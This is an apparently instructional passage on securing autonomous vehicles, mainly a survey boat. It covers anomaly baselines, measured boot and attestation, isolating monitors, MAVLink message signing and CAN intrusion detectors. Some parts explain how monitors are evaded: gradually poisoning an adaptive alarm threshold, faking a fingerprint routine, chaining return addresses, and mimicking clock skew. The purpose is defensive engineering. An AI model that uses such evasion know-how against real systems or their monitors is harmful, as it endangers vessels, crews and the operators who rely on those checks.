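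However, the same detector then did something that the angle rule could not. The team removed the right wing, put it back and removed the left one, and the scores rose sharply both times. They also rose when the team moved the balancing weights and set the battery in the wrong position. Someone could have written a rule for a missing wing, but only after thinking of it. (These were all faults, so the trial gives no evidence about an attacker who is trying to stay hidden.)

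The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If the boat will turn away from its survey line or refuse a command, a false alarm can disrupt work and perhaps reduce safety, so a rule or a well-tested physical model should make that decision. A learned baseline can usefully supplement them by flagging patterns that no rule covers, as long as the operator can investigate its alarms without the boat acting on every one.

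### Making the recording

The ALADDIN demonstrator project's *3.1.1 Identifying sensing deviations* describes how to build a learned baseline, and most of the procedure also applies to the other kinds. The first steps are to list all the sensors, mark those that measure the same thing, and match the time stamps of their readings. Engineers can also add calculated signals for quantities that no sensor measures. For example, a glider has no buoyancy sensor, but its buoyancy can be calculated from its volume and the water's density, pressure and temperature. On the survey boat, a good candidate is the difference between the speed from the satellite receiver and the speed from the log, because false signals can change one without the other.

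The recording then has to cover the conditions in which the boat will work. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes two ways of doing this for computer programs: deliberately exercising as many normal modes as possible, and recording live use. A boat's owner can deliberately run tight turns at every speed, on both tides, with full and nearly empty batteries, because some of these conditions may not come up in an ordinary month. The owner also needs to record ordinary use to learn how often each condition occurs and therefore how many false alarms to expect. ALADDIN recommends including data from several vehicles in a fleet. This broadens the record but blurs the differences between boats, so a deviation that is large for one boat may look normal for the group.

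The owner should record the baseline in the form that the detector will receive. Yang, Lembke and colleagues (2023), in *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets*, worked with gliders that send only a reduced set of data when they surface, so the full record is available only after recovery. A baseline built from the full record might depend on details that are missing from the data sent during a mission. ALADDIN's procedure therefore tests whether the detector still works on reduced data, and its glider detector did. Yang and colleagues also compared their detailed results with the pilots' logs. Such logs are worth keeping because "normal" recordings at sea include events such as shark strikes and fish attaching themselves to the hull, which someone has to remove from the baseline.

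Some of the recorded data should be kept out of training. A model fits the data it was trained on better than new data, so a threshold based on the training data would be too low and cause false alarms. For its glider detector, ALADDIN used 100,000 samples for training, another 100,000 normal samples for choosing the model's settings and 43,000 for a final test that included seven kinds of anomaly. Training took only 51 minutes on one graphics processor, but collecting the data can take much longer. At one sample a minute, the survey boat would need 69 days of continuous work to record 100,000 samples.

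Setting the threshold requires a separate stretch of normal data, and a weekend without false alarms is not enough. A boat that averages one false alarm a day has a one-in-twenty chance of going three days without any. Ten days of held-back data from that boat should contain about ten false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

ALADDIN deals with faults, and its procedure has no step for protecting the baseline itself. The boat needs one because an attacker who can edit the baseline can make an attack look normal. The owner should sign the finished file cryptographically, so that the boat can reject an altered copy, and keep the signing key ashore. The file should also carry a version number and state which boat, software, sensors and season it belongs to, because an unlabelled baseline will eventually be used on the wrong boat. Forrest and colleagues made their records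 specific to the software version, the configuration and even local patterns of use.

### How a baseline goes wrong

The glider's false alarms off Mallorca came from conditions that nobody had recorded. Recording more would help, but it takes days at sea, and some conditions are too rare or dangerous to arrange. For new vehicles, ALADDIN suggests generating artificial data from a model of the vehicle's motion, but the detector must then be adjusted to the real vehicle. Storing the limits of the recorded conditions takes less effort. If waves are higher than any in the baseline, the boat can then report "outside recorded conditions" instead of an anomaly. But an attacker may wait for such weather, so the boat should work farther from the bank when it occurs.

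*Wear and the seasons* slowly change the boat's normal readings. Suppose weed on the speed log makes it read 5% low. At 2 m/s, the predicted position falls 6 metres farther behind the true one every minute, a steady error larger than the boat's usual scatter. The owner can clean the log, make new recordings every season and compare each one with the first as well as the previous one, to catch a trend that is too small to notice from one season to the next. This takes the boat away from paid work. Comparing the boat with the other nine can help explain a change, since weed and cold water should affect them all, but it would also make an attack on the whole fleet look harmless.

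A *software update* immediately invalidates the old fingerprint and may also change the boat's behaviour. The manufacturer should sign the new fingerprint and send it separately from the update. If the boat computes the fingerprint itself after installing an update that an attacker has tampered with, it will record the tampered program as normal. A learned baseline also needs new recordings after an update. If these take ten days and updates arrive monthly, the boat spends a third of its time on a provisional baseline with wider limits. Delaying updates would avoid this but leave known security holes open.

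If an intruder is already present during the recording, the baseline includes the intruder's effects as part of the normal state. Bezemskij and colleagues give the example of someone who disturbs a robot's compass while it is learning, so that the robot later treats the disturbed pattern as normal. To reduce this risk, they protected the robot from attack during the learning phase. For the survey boat, this would mean reinstalling all software from a trusted copy, recording in waters where the owner can check the position independently, and comparing the result with another boat's. However, sheltered water has different waves from those the boat normally meets, so part of the recording still has to happen where protection is weaker. Reinstalling also does not help if the attacker has compromised the manufacturer's own copy.

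Some baselines keep learning while the system works, which avoids the need for new recordings but allows *slow poisoning*. Bezemskij and colleagues suggest that their method could learn continuously and would always remain sensitive to abrupt changes, so an attacker would make gradual ones. Suppose the boat keeps updating its estimate of normal scatter and sets its alarm threshold at 3.2 times that estimate, or 16 metres when the scatter is 5. In open water, where small errors do no harm, a spoofer pushes the reported position alternately to port and starboard, gently at first and eventually by nearly 9 metres each way. The average error stays at zero, but the learned scatter rises to 10 metres and the threshold to 32. If the pushes grow slowly enough, they cause hardly any alarms. When the boat later reaches the bank, the spoofer can add 15 metres of drift a minute and almost never trigger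 the detector.

The owner could cap the learned scatter, but a loose cap removes most of the protection. With a 7-metre cap, the threshold can rise to about 22 metres, and the 15-metre drift then gets past three checks in a row four times out of five, up from one in five at the original threshold. For quantities used to keep the boat from running aground, it is safer to freeze the baseline and have a person compare each change with the signed original before approving it. This causes more false alarms in rough weather and takes up the reviewer's time. The system can keep learning the baseline for quantities whose limits matter less, such as battery temperature.

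The last difficulty arises when the system learns. An autopilot that adjusts its steering from experience will behave differently in June than it did in April, even without interference. Its stored parameters also change, so their fingerprint no longer matches the recorded one. Forrest and colleagues noted in 1996 that they had made no provision for the "self" to change over time, and a learning machine needs that provision. The strictest solution is to let the boat collect experience at sea but learn only ashore, and to treat each new set of parameters as a software update with its own tests and signed baseline. The boat then cannot adapt during a voyage, which may have been the reason for buying a learning autopilot. If it must adapt at sea, the owner can set written limits that apply whatever it learns, such as a maximum rudder angle and a minimum distance from the bank. An intruder could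 still change the steering within those limits, and the boat would have no reliable way to distinguish that change from its own learning.

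## Checking software against a known good state and protecting the checker

Suppose an intruder replaces both the survey boat's autopilot and the routine that computes the autopilot's fingerprint. Instead of computing a fingerprint, the new routine returns the one in the owner's baseline, so the boat passes every check and leaves harbour. Signing the baseline does not prevent this, because the intruder faked the measurement without changing the baseline.

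A second routine that checks the first would not help either, since an intruder with full control of the computer can replace both. Part of the check must be somewhere the intruder cannot change it, such as on a separate chip or in memory that no program can overwrite. This part is called the *root of trust*, and the other checks rely on it being correct. It can be tiny because it only has to check the next piece of software, which can then check the one after that.

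### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. On the boat, a short program in read-only memory loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system, and the operating system loads the autopilot. In a *measured boot*, each stage computes a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the next stage before starting it, and sends the hash to a protected register, usually in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

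No program can write a number of its own choosing into the register. It can only *extend* the register:

new value = H(old value followed by measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a number of 256 bits. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the hashes of the bootloader, the operating system and the autopilot, the register takes these values after a restart:

R₁ = H(0 followed by m₁)

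R₂ = H(R₁ followed by m₂)

R₃ = H(R₂ followed by m₃)

If an attacker has altered the autopilot, its hash is no longer m₃, and the last step gives a different value, R₃′, before the altered program executes its first instruction. The program can keep extending the register, but to restore R₃ it would have to find an *x* for which H(R₃′ followed by *x*) equals R₃. The best known method is guessing, which would take about 10⁷⁷ guesses on average. Restarting the computer resets the register to zero but also restarts the measuring.

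The final number does not show which stage changed, so the computer also keeps a list of the separate measurements. This list can sit in ordinary memory because anyone can recompute the final number from it, and the result from an edited list won't match the register.

*RFC 9334*, an overview of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the internet's main standards body, notes that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. Another component has to supply them, so the code that makes the first measurement is part of the root of trust, as the chip is. A tampered bootloader can send false measurements of everything that starts after it. The read-only program measured the bootloader, so the bootloader's own hash will still be wrong, but whoever reads the list should disregard every entry after the first bad one.

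Measured boot records what started without blocking anything. *Secure boot* refuses to start any stage that lacks a valid signature. The boat should have both, because an attacker may install an old version of the autopilot that has a known weakness but carries the manufacturer's genuine signature. Secure boot may let that version start, but its measurement will differ from the current version's.

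### Attestation

A party outside the boat still has to compare the register with the correct value. *Attestation* is a signed report that a device uses to prove to another party what software it is running. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among an *attester*, which produces the evidence, a *verifier*, which judges it, and a *relying party*, which acts on the verdict. Here the boat is the attester, a server in the owner's office is the verifier, and the operator's control station is the relying party. The manufacturer supplies the correct hashes and vouches for the security chip.

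A check before departure could run like this:

1. The server sends the boat a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The security chip signs the nonce together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The boat sends the signed report and the list of measurements to the server.
4. The server checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the register from the list, and compares each measurement with the manufacturer's.
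5. The server sends its signed verdict to the control station, and the operator lets the boat sail or keeps it in harbour.

Without the nonce, an intruder could record a good report in March and replay it in June. However, the nonce only shows that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that the signed values may be much older, so a boat that started a week ago would send a freshly signed report of last week's software.

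This procedure meets the requirement that the boat report any change to the autopilot before its motors start. It needs a working link to the server, which is easy to get in harbour but not at sea. A TPM can also enforce the requirement without a link by *sealing* a key, so that the chip releases it only when the register holds a given value. If the motor controller will not start without the key, an altered autopilot cannot run the motors. However, every legitimate update also changes the register, so the owner must seal the key again each time. If the owner forgets, the motors will not start even though the autopilot is sound.

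The boat can also require attestation from the operator's control station on shore, since malware there could send commands that carry the operator's genuine credentials. Birkholz and colleagues describe industrial equipment that accepts commands only from devices that have proved their own software is in order.

### What to measure

The autopilot program is only one of the things an attacker might change:

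| Item | Possible tampering on the boat | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware of the computer, sensors and motor controller | The speed log's firmware reports a false speed | The manufacturer's hash of each version |
| Settings | The spoofing detector's threshold goes from 16 to 160 metres | A hash signed by the owner, and a permitted range |
| Mission files | The chart shows the bank 100 metres farther east | The signature of the person who approved that day's mission |
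| Weights of learned models | A radar classifier no longer reports small craft | A hash signed after the model's last test |

Regenscheid (2017) notes in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft NIST guide (SP 800-193), that one system may contain tens or hundreds of small processors, each with its own firmware. A perfect measurement of the autopilot gives no information about the firmware in the speed log. Settings are harder to check than programs because people are supposed to change them. A fixed hash would raise an alarm at every legitimate adjustment, so the table adds a permitted range. The range would catch a 160-metre threshold even if the attacker had stolen the owner's signing key.

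A matching hash shows only that someone approved the file, so an autonomous boat will still pass the check if attackers have compromised the manufacturer and got malicious autopilot software signed.

### Protect, detect, recover

SP 800-193, which NIST published in final form in May 2018, sets out three principles for firmware: protection (accepting only signed updates and preventing any other change), detection (checking code before it runs) and recovery (restoring a good copy). Its draft requires that a successful attack on the firmware not by itself defeat the detector or the information it uses, so a designer cannot store the reference hash beside the program it describes and protect both with the same mechanism.

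Under the draft, a detector "shall" be capable of starting a recovery, but it only "should" be capable of logging the event and creating a notification. A builder could therefore follow every mandatory clause and deliver a boat that repairs itself after each intrusion without the operator ever learning of it. A buyer copying the draft into a contract should change "should" to "shall" for both logging and notification.

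Regenscheid also warns that restoring the version the attacker has just broken into leaves the boat open to the same attack, and that overwriting the tampered firmware destroys the evidence of how it happened. The boat should keep a copy of the tampered firmware and should not restore versions with known weaknesses. It also needs to time the restart carefully. If a restart takes 90 seconds and a current of half a metre per second flows towards the bank, the boat drifts 45 metres without steering.

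### Changes after the boat has started

A measurement taken at start-up goes out of date, but it can be repeated. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on a small self-driving car. At intervals of one, three or five seconds, the car's main computer hashed the settings and weights of the neural network that recognises obstacles and compared the result with a stored value. The researchers altered the files five times under each condition, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second, and the check caught every change. In the run they timed, detection took 0.030 seconds and restoring the files took another 0.002, while a spare recognition program took over. In a separate run, the car still halted at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack.

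The perfect score is unsurprising, because changing a file changes its hash. The detection time of 0.030 seconds must be a favourable case, since a change made just after a check goes unnoticed until the next one, up to five seconds later. At top speed the car covers almost nine metres in five seconds. A bigger weakness is that the computer under attack also computed the hash. The attack altered the files but not the checking program, so the experiment did not test an intruder who replaces both. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that hashing every file this often may be impractical in a full-size vehicle, and suggest checking only safety-critical files, at staggered times or after events such as an update.

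Even a hash computed on protected hardware misses some attacks. For example, an intruder may alter the copy of a program running in working memory while leaving the file on disk intact. The check can hash that copy too, but only the parts that are supposed to stay constant.

An intruder can also make legitimate code run in the wrong order. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores the address to return to in memory. If a faulty input routine lets an overlong radio message overwrite that address, the sender can choose where the program goes next. By chaining many such jumps through short pieces of the existing program, an attacker can make it do almost anything without adding or changing any instructions, so every hash of the code still matches.

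### Attesting the path

C-FLAT, short for control-flow attestation, addresses the wrong-order attack by hashing the path that a program takes. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, divided a program into blocks that each end in a branch, and extended a running hash at every branch with the same construction as the boot register:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of the block the program is leaving. The code that computes the hash runs in a protected area of the processor, which signs the final value together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier has already computed the values that legitimate paths produce.

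Suppose the boat's radio routine has four blocks: A reads a command, B checks the sender, C carries out the command and D refuses it. The legitimate paths are A-B-C and A-B-D. An attacker who overwrites a return address may send the program straight from A to C, which produces a hash that is not on the verifier's list. A subtler attack changes the stored result of the sender check from no to yes. The program then follows A-B-C, a legitimate path, and the verifier can detect the attack only with separate evidence that the operator sent no command. A third attack changes the number of degrees in a genuine steering order. The program follows the right path with the wrong data, so the hash is the same as for the unaltered order. Abera and colleagues explicitly leave this last kind of attack out of scope. Spoofed satellite positions would pass the check for the same reason.

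The method also adds work at every branch, and the number of legitimate paths grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow over a million paths. Loops add more, since ten repetitions give a different hash from eleven. Abera and colleagues treat each loop as a separate small program to keep the list manageable. Their prototype attested the software of a syringe pump, which has only 13,000 instructions, far fewer than a full autopilot. They call listing all paths through a general program an open problem.

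Later designs reduce the work by attesting less. DIAT, a 2019 scheme for cooperating autonomous systems such as drones, covers only the software modules that produced a particular piece of data. A drone that receives a position from its neighbour can then decide whether to trust it without a report on the neighbour's whole computer. ARI, a 2023 scheme for real-time missions, lets the owner divide the software into compartments and attest the execution of the critical ones. Both schemes miss attacks that stay within the unattested parts, so they depend on somebody choosing the right parts to attest. Tracing hardware built into the processor can also record the jumps. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) describes an earlier system that does this without slowing the program and checks the recorded jumps when the processor is idle. A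 busy autopilot has little idle time, so the check may come late.

The same paper's main contribution is PAIR, a hardware design that responds to a violation by blocking the offending task until someone has updated it, while other tasks continue. If the attack came through the boat's radio routine, the boat would lose its radio but could still steer. However, an attacker who only wants to disable the boat's radio can provoke a violation on purpose. If the offending task is the steering, the boat needs another controller ready to take over.

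### Checking in time

Suppose an altered autopilot steers the boat straight towards a bank 60 metres away at 2 metres per second. The boat will reach the bank in 30 seconds, and a separate controller needs 15 seconds to turn it away, which leaves 15 seconds for detection and none for the operator to respond. If the boat attests its software every 20 seconds and the verdict takes 2 seconds, the worst-case detection delay is 22 seconds, which is too long. Halving the attestation interval reduces the delay to 12 seconds, which is within the limit, while halving the verdict time only reduces it to 21 seconds.

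*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from measurements of real security hardware combined with simulated vehicles approaching roadside equipment. A verdict counted only if it was correct, rested on fresh evidence and arrived before a physical deadline that changed with the vehicle's distance and speed. The attestation interval mattered about as much as decision time, and an owner can shorten the interval without buying new hardware. More frequent checks take processor time from the autopilot, so the owner should first find out how much the boat can spare.

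### Keeping the monitor out of reach

Attestation checks software, but the boat also needs a monitor for its behaviour, such as the program that compares the rudder angle with the rate of turn. An intruder will want to disable this monitor too.

*Separate hardware* is the strongest protection. If the monitor runs on its own processor with its own memory, an intruder who controls the autopilot cannot edit the monitor. It should also have its own power supply, or the autopilot may be able to switch it off. These measures do not prevent physical tampering. Abera and colleagues assume there are no physical attacks, as designers of attestation usually do, but a boat left unattended at a mooring should at least have a sealed case and a switch that records when the case is opened.

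*One-way data flow* limits what an intruder can do over the monitor's connections. A cable with a transmitting wire but no receiving wire can carry sensor readings to the monitor and nothing back, so a compromised monitor cannot interfere with the autopilot. A second one-way link can carry alarms from the monitor to a radio, so an intruder who arrives by radio cannot reach the monitor. Malformed sensor readings can still get in, so the monitor should accept only short, fixed-length messages. The second link also blocks the verifier's nonces, so the monitor has to time-stamp its reports instead. It needs its own clock for this, because an attacker who fakes the satellite signals can also fake the time.

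A *heartbeat* is a short signed message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals, and a missing heartbeat triggers an alarm. Without heartbeats, an operator could not tell whether a monitor was silent because it had detected nothing or because an intruder had switched it off. The monitor should send each heartbeat only after completing its checks, because a separate timer could keep transmitting after the checks had stopped. Each message also needs a counter so that the receiver can detect replayed messages.

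Radio gaps make this harder because they can cause false alarms. If the link drops for more than 15 seconds three times a day and each drop raises an alarm on the operator's screen, ten boats produce 30 false alarms a day, three times what the contract allows. A small circuit on board can watch for short gaps, while the shore station waits longer before raising an alarm. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter version, a protected timer that restarts a computer when fresh attestation results stop arriving. They intended it for malware that keeps control of a device by blocking updates. On the boat, anyone who could jam the radio could use that timer to restart the autopilot while the boat is close to the bank.

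*Logs that can only be added to* preserve what happened before an intruder gained control. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder could still recompute the whole chain or delete the last hour of entries. The monitor should therefore regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries ashore, where the intruder cannot alter them. Entries written after the break-in may be false from the start, and the chain does not protect against this. Regenscheid adds that owners should restrict who may read such logs, because they also help attackers find weak points.

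### NASA's R2U2 monitor

R2U2, a monitor for small drones, puts several of these ideas into practice. In *R2U2*, Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier describe a version that detects security threats. They built it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one job. An attacker cannot reprogram the circuits in flight, and the monitor puts no load on the drone's weak flight computer. The monitor took in 128 signals and used 40% of the chip's registers and 64% of its logic tables.

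The monitor checks rules about the order and timing of events. In one test, an attacker sent a legitimate type of command that changes the autopilot's settings, with values that made the aircraft pitch up and down. Neither the command nor the pitching proves an attack, because operators do adjust settings and turbulence also shakes aircraft. The rule therefore combined them:

C ∧ ◇[0,1200] □[0,300] O

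C means that a command to change settings has arrived, and O means that the aircraft is oscillating. The symbol ◇ means "at some moment within this interval" and □ means "throughout this interval". The rule is true if an oscillation begins within 1,200 time steps of the command and lasts for 300 steps. The results of such rules go into a *Bayesian network*, a model that computes which cause is most probable. For example, if satellite reception is disturbed, spoofing is more likely when the altitude sensors agree with each other, and a faulty sensor is more likely when they do not.

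Schumann and colleagues ran three tests of a monitor for NASA's DragonEye, a drone with a wingspan of 1.1 metres. In the first test, the monitor flagged both harmful settings. In the second, an attacker's ground station flooded the drone with commands to fly elsewhere, and the monitor's rules flagged the bad packets, unusual requests and repeated commands. In the third, a spoofer led the drone off its route, and the monitor detected a growing gap between the satellite position and the inertial sensor readings.

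All three took place in simulation or with the flight computer on a laboratory bench, and Schumann and colleagues give no false alarm rate. If the time steps are 200 milliseconds, as marked on their plots, the oscillation had to last a minute to satisfy the rule, which is longer than the survey boat has. People spent about 26 hours writing and correcting the rules, on top of about 90 hours of set-up and simulation. Schumann and colleagues call this manual work a major bottleneck.

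The monitor was also not fully isolated, because it took its sensor and motor readings from the flight software. The researchers did not model an attack that compromised that software. An altered autopilot could have sent the monitor false readings showing a calm, level flight. To avoid this, the survey boat's gyroscope, compass and satellite receiver should connect directly to the monitor as well as to the autopilot.

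### One more thing to attack

A monitor is itself new code, with its own mistakes, connections and updates, so it can add new ways for a system to fail. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-monitoring software, which thousands of organisations then installed. In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which watches computers for intruders, crashed millions of them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists both among failures of whole systems, which often arise because designers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly.

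However, the monitor can be much simpler than what it monitors. Steering a boat through traffic may take a neural network that nobody fully understands, but comparing the rudder with the rate of turn takes only simple arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding complex components with simpler ones, layer by layer, until the last guard is simple enough for engineers to understand thoroughly and test by conventional methods. Engineers can also prove very small components correct. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* cites VRASED, an attestation design that uses formally verified cryptographic libraries and whose developers also verified the added hardware that protects the attestation software.

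This defence works only while the monitor stays small. R2U2's circuits were fixed, but the prototype board also ran a full Linux operating system, which prepared the signals and did part of the probability calculation. An intruder who gained control of Linux could have distorted the results without altering the circuits. Adding learned detectors, remote configuration and a web page for the operator would bring back the complexity that the separate chip was meant to avoid.

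The monitor's powers matter as much as its size. An attacker who captures a monitor that can only read signals and send alarms can hide an attack or raise false alarms, but cannot steer the boat. Letting the monitor take the helm gives the attacker a second way to run the boat aground. The boat near the bank needs this power anyway, because if its autopilot is altered there is no time to wait for the operator. The owner can still restrict the monitor to one action, such as slowing down and turning away from the bank, and fix that action in hardware. The owner should also allow changes to the monitor only in harbour, when somebody presses a button inside its case. A mistake in the monitor then cannot be fixed until the boat returns, which is acceptable on a voyage of a few days but a serious drawback on one of several months.

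## Detecting unauthorised commands and network intrusion

An order to the survey boat travels in two stages. The operator's control station sends it by radio to the boat's main computer, where the autopilot turns it into a rudder angle and a motor speed. The autopilot then sends these to the rudder and the motor controller over a cable that all the boat's devices share. An attacker can insert forged commands at either stage, and a check on the radio link does not protect the cable.

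### What a signed message proves

Many drones and uncrewed boats use MAVLink, a common message format for vehicles and their control stations. Each message includes a number identifying its sender, but the sender fills it in, so a forger can enter the operator's number. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. Without message signing, anyone who can reach PX4's MAVLink interface can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on the vehicle. GCVE (2026), another catalogue, listed no known attacks through this flaw when the entry appeared on 31 March 2026.

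MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes the remedy. The control station and the vehicle share a secret key of 32 bytes, and the sender adds 13 bytes to every message. One byte identifies the link, six give the time in units of ten microseconds since the start of 2015, and six are the signature:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key, message, link, time)

The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. A forger without the key has about one chance in 280 trillion per guess. The receiver also discards any message timestamped earlier than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind its own clock. This stops an attacker from replaying a recorded order. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)*, a guide for programmers, adds that all links must share one record of past timestamps, otherwise an attacker could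 replay an order from one link on another.

Protection against replay depends on the vehicle knowing the time. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot saves its time when someone installs the key and at an orderly shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved time at the next start is usually that of the key's installation. If the owner installed the key in March and an attacker recorded an order in May, a vehicle restarting in June may accept that order as new. This gap closes when the vehicle receives a genuine message or gets the time from its satellite receiver. MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute, which would nearly eliminate the gap.

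Message signing is off by default in PX4, and turning it on has no effect until someone installs a key. Even then, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message: radio status, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. The equipment that sends them may be unable to sign, and ignoring a real collision warning would be dangerous. However, the exception also lets an attacker report aircraft that aren't there.

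A valid signature proves only that the sender had the key. If ten boats and three operators share one key, a thief who extracts it from one boat can sign orders to the other nine, and nobody can tell from the log which operator gave an order. Each operator should therefore have a separate key. The protocol allows this, but the standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link, so the builder has to do extra work.

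The builder also has to add an alert to warn the operator of attempts to take control. One bad signature is weak evidence of an attempt, because MAVLink's checksum does not cover the signature bytes, and radio noise can corrupt them in a message that still passes the checksum. The boat should refuse and log every message with a bad signature, and alert the operator when several arrive within a minute.

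### A network without sender addresses

MAVLink's signature protects an order only until the autopilot accepts it. On board, cars and many other vehicles use the Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared cable on which every device receives every message. NMEA 2000, the usual network for instruments on boats, is built on CAN. A CAN message begins with a number that gives its priority and its meaning, such as "rudder angle", but nothing in the message proves which device sent it. NMEA 2000 adds the sender's address, but a hostile device can fake it. A standard CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, so MAVLink's 13-byte signature would not fit.

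Cho and Shin, in *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, describe three attacks by an intruder who controls a device on this network. Adding false messages raises the number of messages per second and silencing a device lowers it, so counting messages reveals both. A *masquerade* is harder to detect because the intruder silences one device and sends its messages from another at the usual rate. The researchers who remotely stopped a Jeep Cherokee on a highway needed a masquerade because, when they only added false messages, the car switched off the collision-prevention system they were using to brake.

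Cho and Shin's detector, CIDS, recognises devices by their clocks. Each device times its messages with its own quartz crystal, and crystals run at slightly different rates. If a device sends a message every 20 milliseconds and its clock is off by 80 parts per million, each message is only 1.6 microseconds out. After 100 seconds, however, the error has grown to 8 milliseconds. CIDS takes messages in batches of 20, measures how far they have slipped from the expected schedule, and adds the slip to a running total, *O*. For an undisturbed device, the total grows along a straight line:

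O = S × t + e

Here *t* is the elapsed time, *e* is the residual, and the slope *S* is the clock's error, which serves as the device's fingerprint. If another device takes over the messages, the slope changes and the residuals move away from zero. CIDS adds them up to detect small but persistent changes:

L ← max(0, L + (e − μ)/σ − κ)

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past residuals, and κ is an allowance for noise. CIDS raises an alarm when the sum *L* exceeds 5, and keeps a similar sum for changes in the other direction. With κ at 5, the value Cho and Shin used, a residual seven standard deviations above the mean adds 2 to the sum. Three such residuals in a row raise the alarm, but a single one followed by a normal batch has no lasting effect.

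In a 2013 Honda Accord, four devices had clock errors of about 78, 96, 200 and 266 parts per million. Cho and Shin imitated a masquerade by making the detector read one device's messages as another's. The message rate stayed the same, but the slope changed and CIDS raised an alarm. They then constructed four sets of 300 attacks from 30 minutes of recorded traffic, about 2.25 million messages. CIDS caught every attack of the hardest kind, a perfectly timed masquerade, with a false alarm rate of 0.055%.

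A message sent every 20 milliseconds fills 9,000 batches an hour. If that percentage applies to each batch, CIDS would raise about five false alarms an hour for that one type of message. The boat's contract allows only one a day when checking for false positions. Cho and Shin therefore added a second check, which uses the fact that two messages from the same device tend to be early or late together. The correlation was 0.92 for one such pair in a Honda and almost zero for messages from different devices. Using both checks removed every false alarm from the recording, but the recording lasted only half an hour, which is too short to show that the rate is low enough for the boat.

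CIDS needs so little computing power that the prototype ran on an Arduino Uno, a simple hobbyist's board. But an attacker can fool it by copying the target's timing. Cho and Shin mention heating or cooling the hostile device until its clock matches, which would defeat the slope check but probably not the correlation check. The attacker can also use software to adjust the interval between messages. For the Honda masquerade, the adjustment would be less than four microseconds per message, and researchers have since used this method on a real car.

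CIDS's clock check also cannot identify the sender of one-off messages, such as an order to lower the boat's sonar, because they have no regular interval to measure. It would not detect an intruder who controls the autopilot itself, because the rudder messages would come from the right device with the right clock. The intruder could even replay yesterday's rudder messages, because standard CAN messages carry no time stamp to show their age.

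### Rules about what the vehicle may do

When the right device sends a harmful message on time, a detector has to look at the vehicle's behaviour instead. Mitchell and Chen, in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection of Malicious Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Behavior Rule Specifications*, propose a rule-based detector called BRUIDS. They listed seven threats to a military drone and wrote a rule for each. For example, the drone must keep its landing gear up when it is away from its home base, since an attacker might lower the gear to land and capture it. A breach of that rule is a logical formula:

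(gear = deployed) ∧ (location ≠ home base)

The formulas for the seven rules divide the drone's possible states into safe and unsafe ones. Recording every variable in detail would have given about 10²⁸ states, so Mitchell and Chen kept only the distinctions needed to apply the rules. They combined latitude, longitude and altitude, for instance, into one variable with three values: home base, friendly air corridor or battle zone. This left 4,608 states, of which 165 are safe.

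In the intrusion detection system BRUIDS, a neighbouring drone or a ground station monitors a drone and computes the share of time that drone spends in safe states. If the share falls below a threshold, BRUIDS treats the drone as compromised. Mitchell and Chen tested this only in simulation, assuming that the monitor misreads the drone's state 1% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, BRUIDS wrongly flagged 2.3% of healthy drones. It missed fewer than one in 100,000 attackers who attacked constantly, but 35.5% of those who attacked a tenth of the time.

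A stricter threshold catches more of the patient attackers. To miss only 1% of those who attacked a fifth of the time, Mitchell and Chen had to raise the threshold above 0.999, which flagged 7% of healthy drones. If the monitor misread the state 5% of the time, the share of healthy drones flagged rose to 30%. They suggest adjusting the threshold to the type of attacker and the amount of noise, but acknowledge that determining both during a mission needs more research. They also left detection delay for later work and did not measure how much computation the monitor needs, although looking up one of 4,608 states should take very little.

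The survey boat could use rules of this kind, but it should not average the results over time. If it spends two minutes of an hour outside its permitted area, its score is still 0.97, yet two minutes is long enough to hit the bank. The boat should raise an alarm as soon as it breaks a rule about where it may go. It can also check its own behaviour without a neighbour, provided that the monitor and its sensor connections are separate from the autopilot. Like any rule-based system, BRUIDS misses threats that its designers overlooked.

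### Learning the order of messages

*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) introduces DUDE-IDS, a detector that learns which sequences of messages are normal and which indicate an attack. An order to land, for example, is normal at the end of a mission but suspicious during take-off. DUDE-IDS runs on the drone's mission computer, which handles demanding tasks such as recognising objects and exchanges MAVLink messages with the flight controller.

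The detector converts each message into 60 to 80 numbers that represent its type, length, sequence number and settings, the drone's current and previous states, and other features. A *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier items in a sequence, classifies 20 messages at a time as normal or as one of four attacks: satellite spoofing, replay, message flooding, or alteration of commands on their way to the drone. It classifies the latest 20 again after every five new messages.

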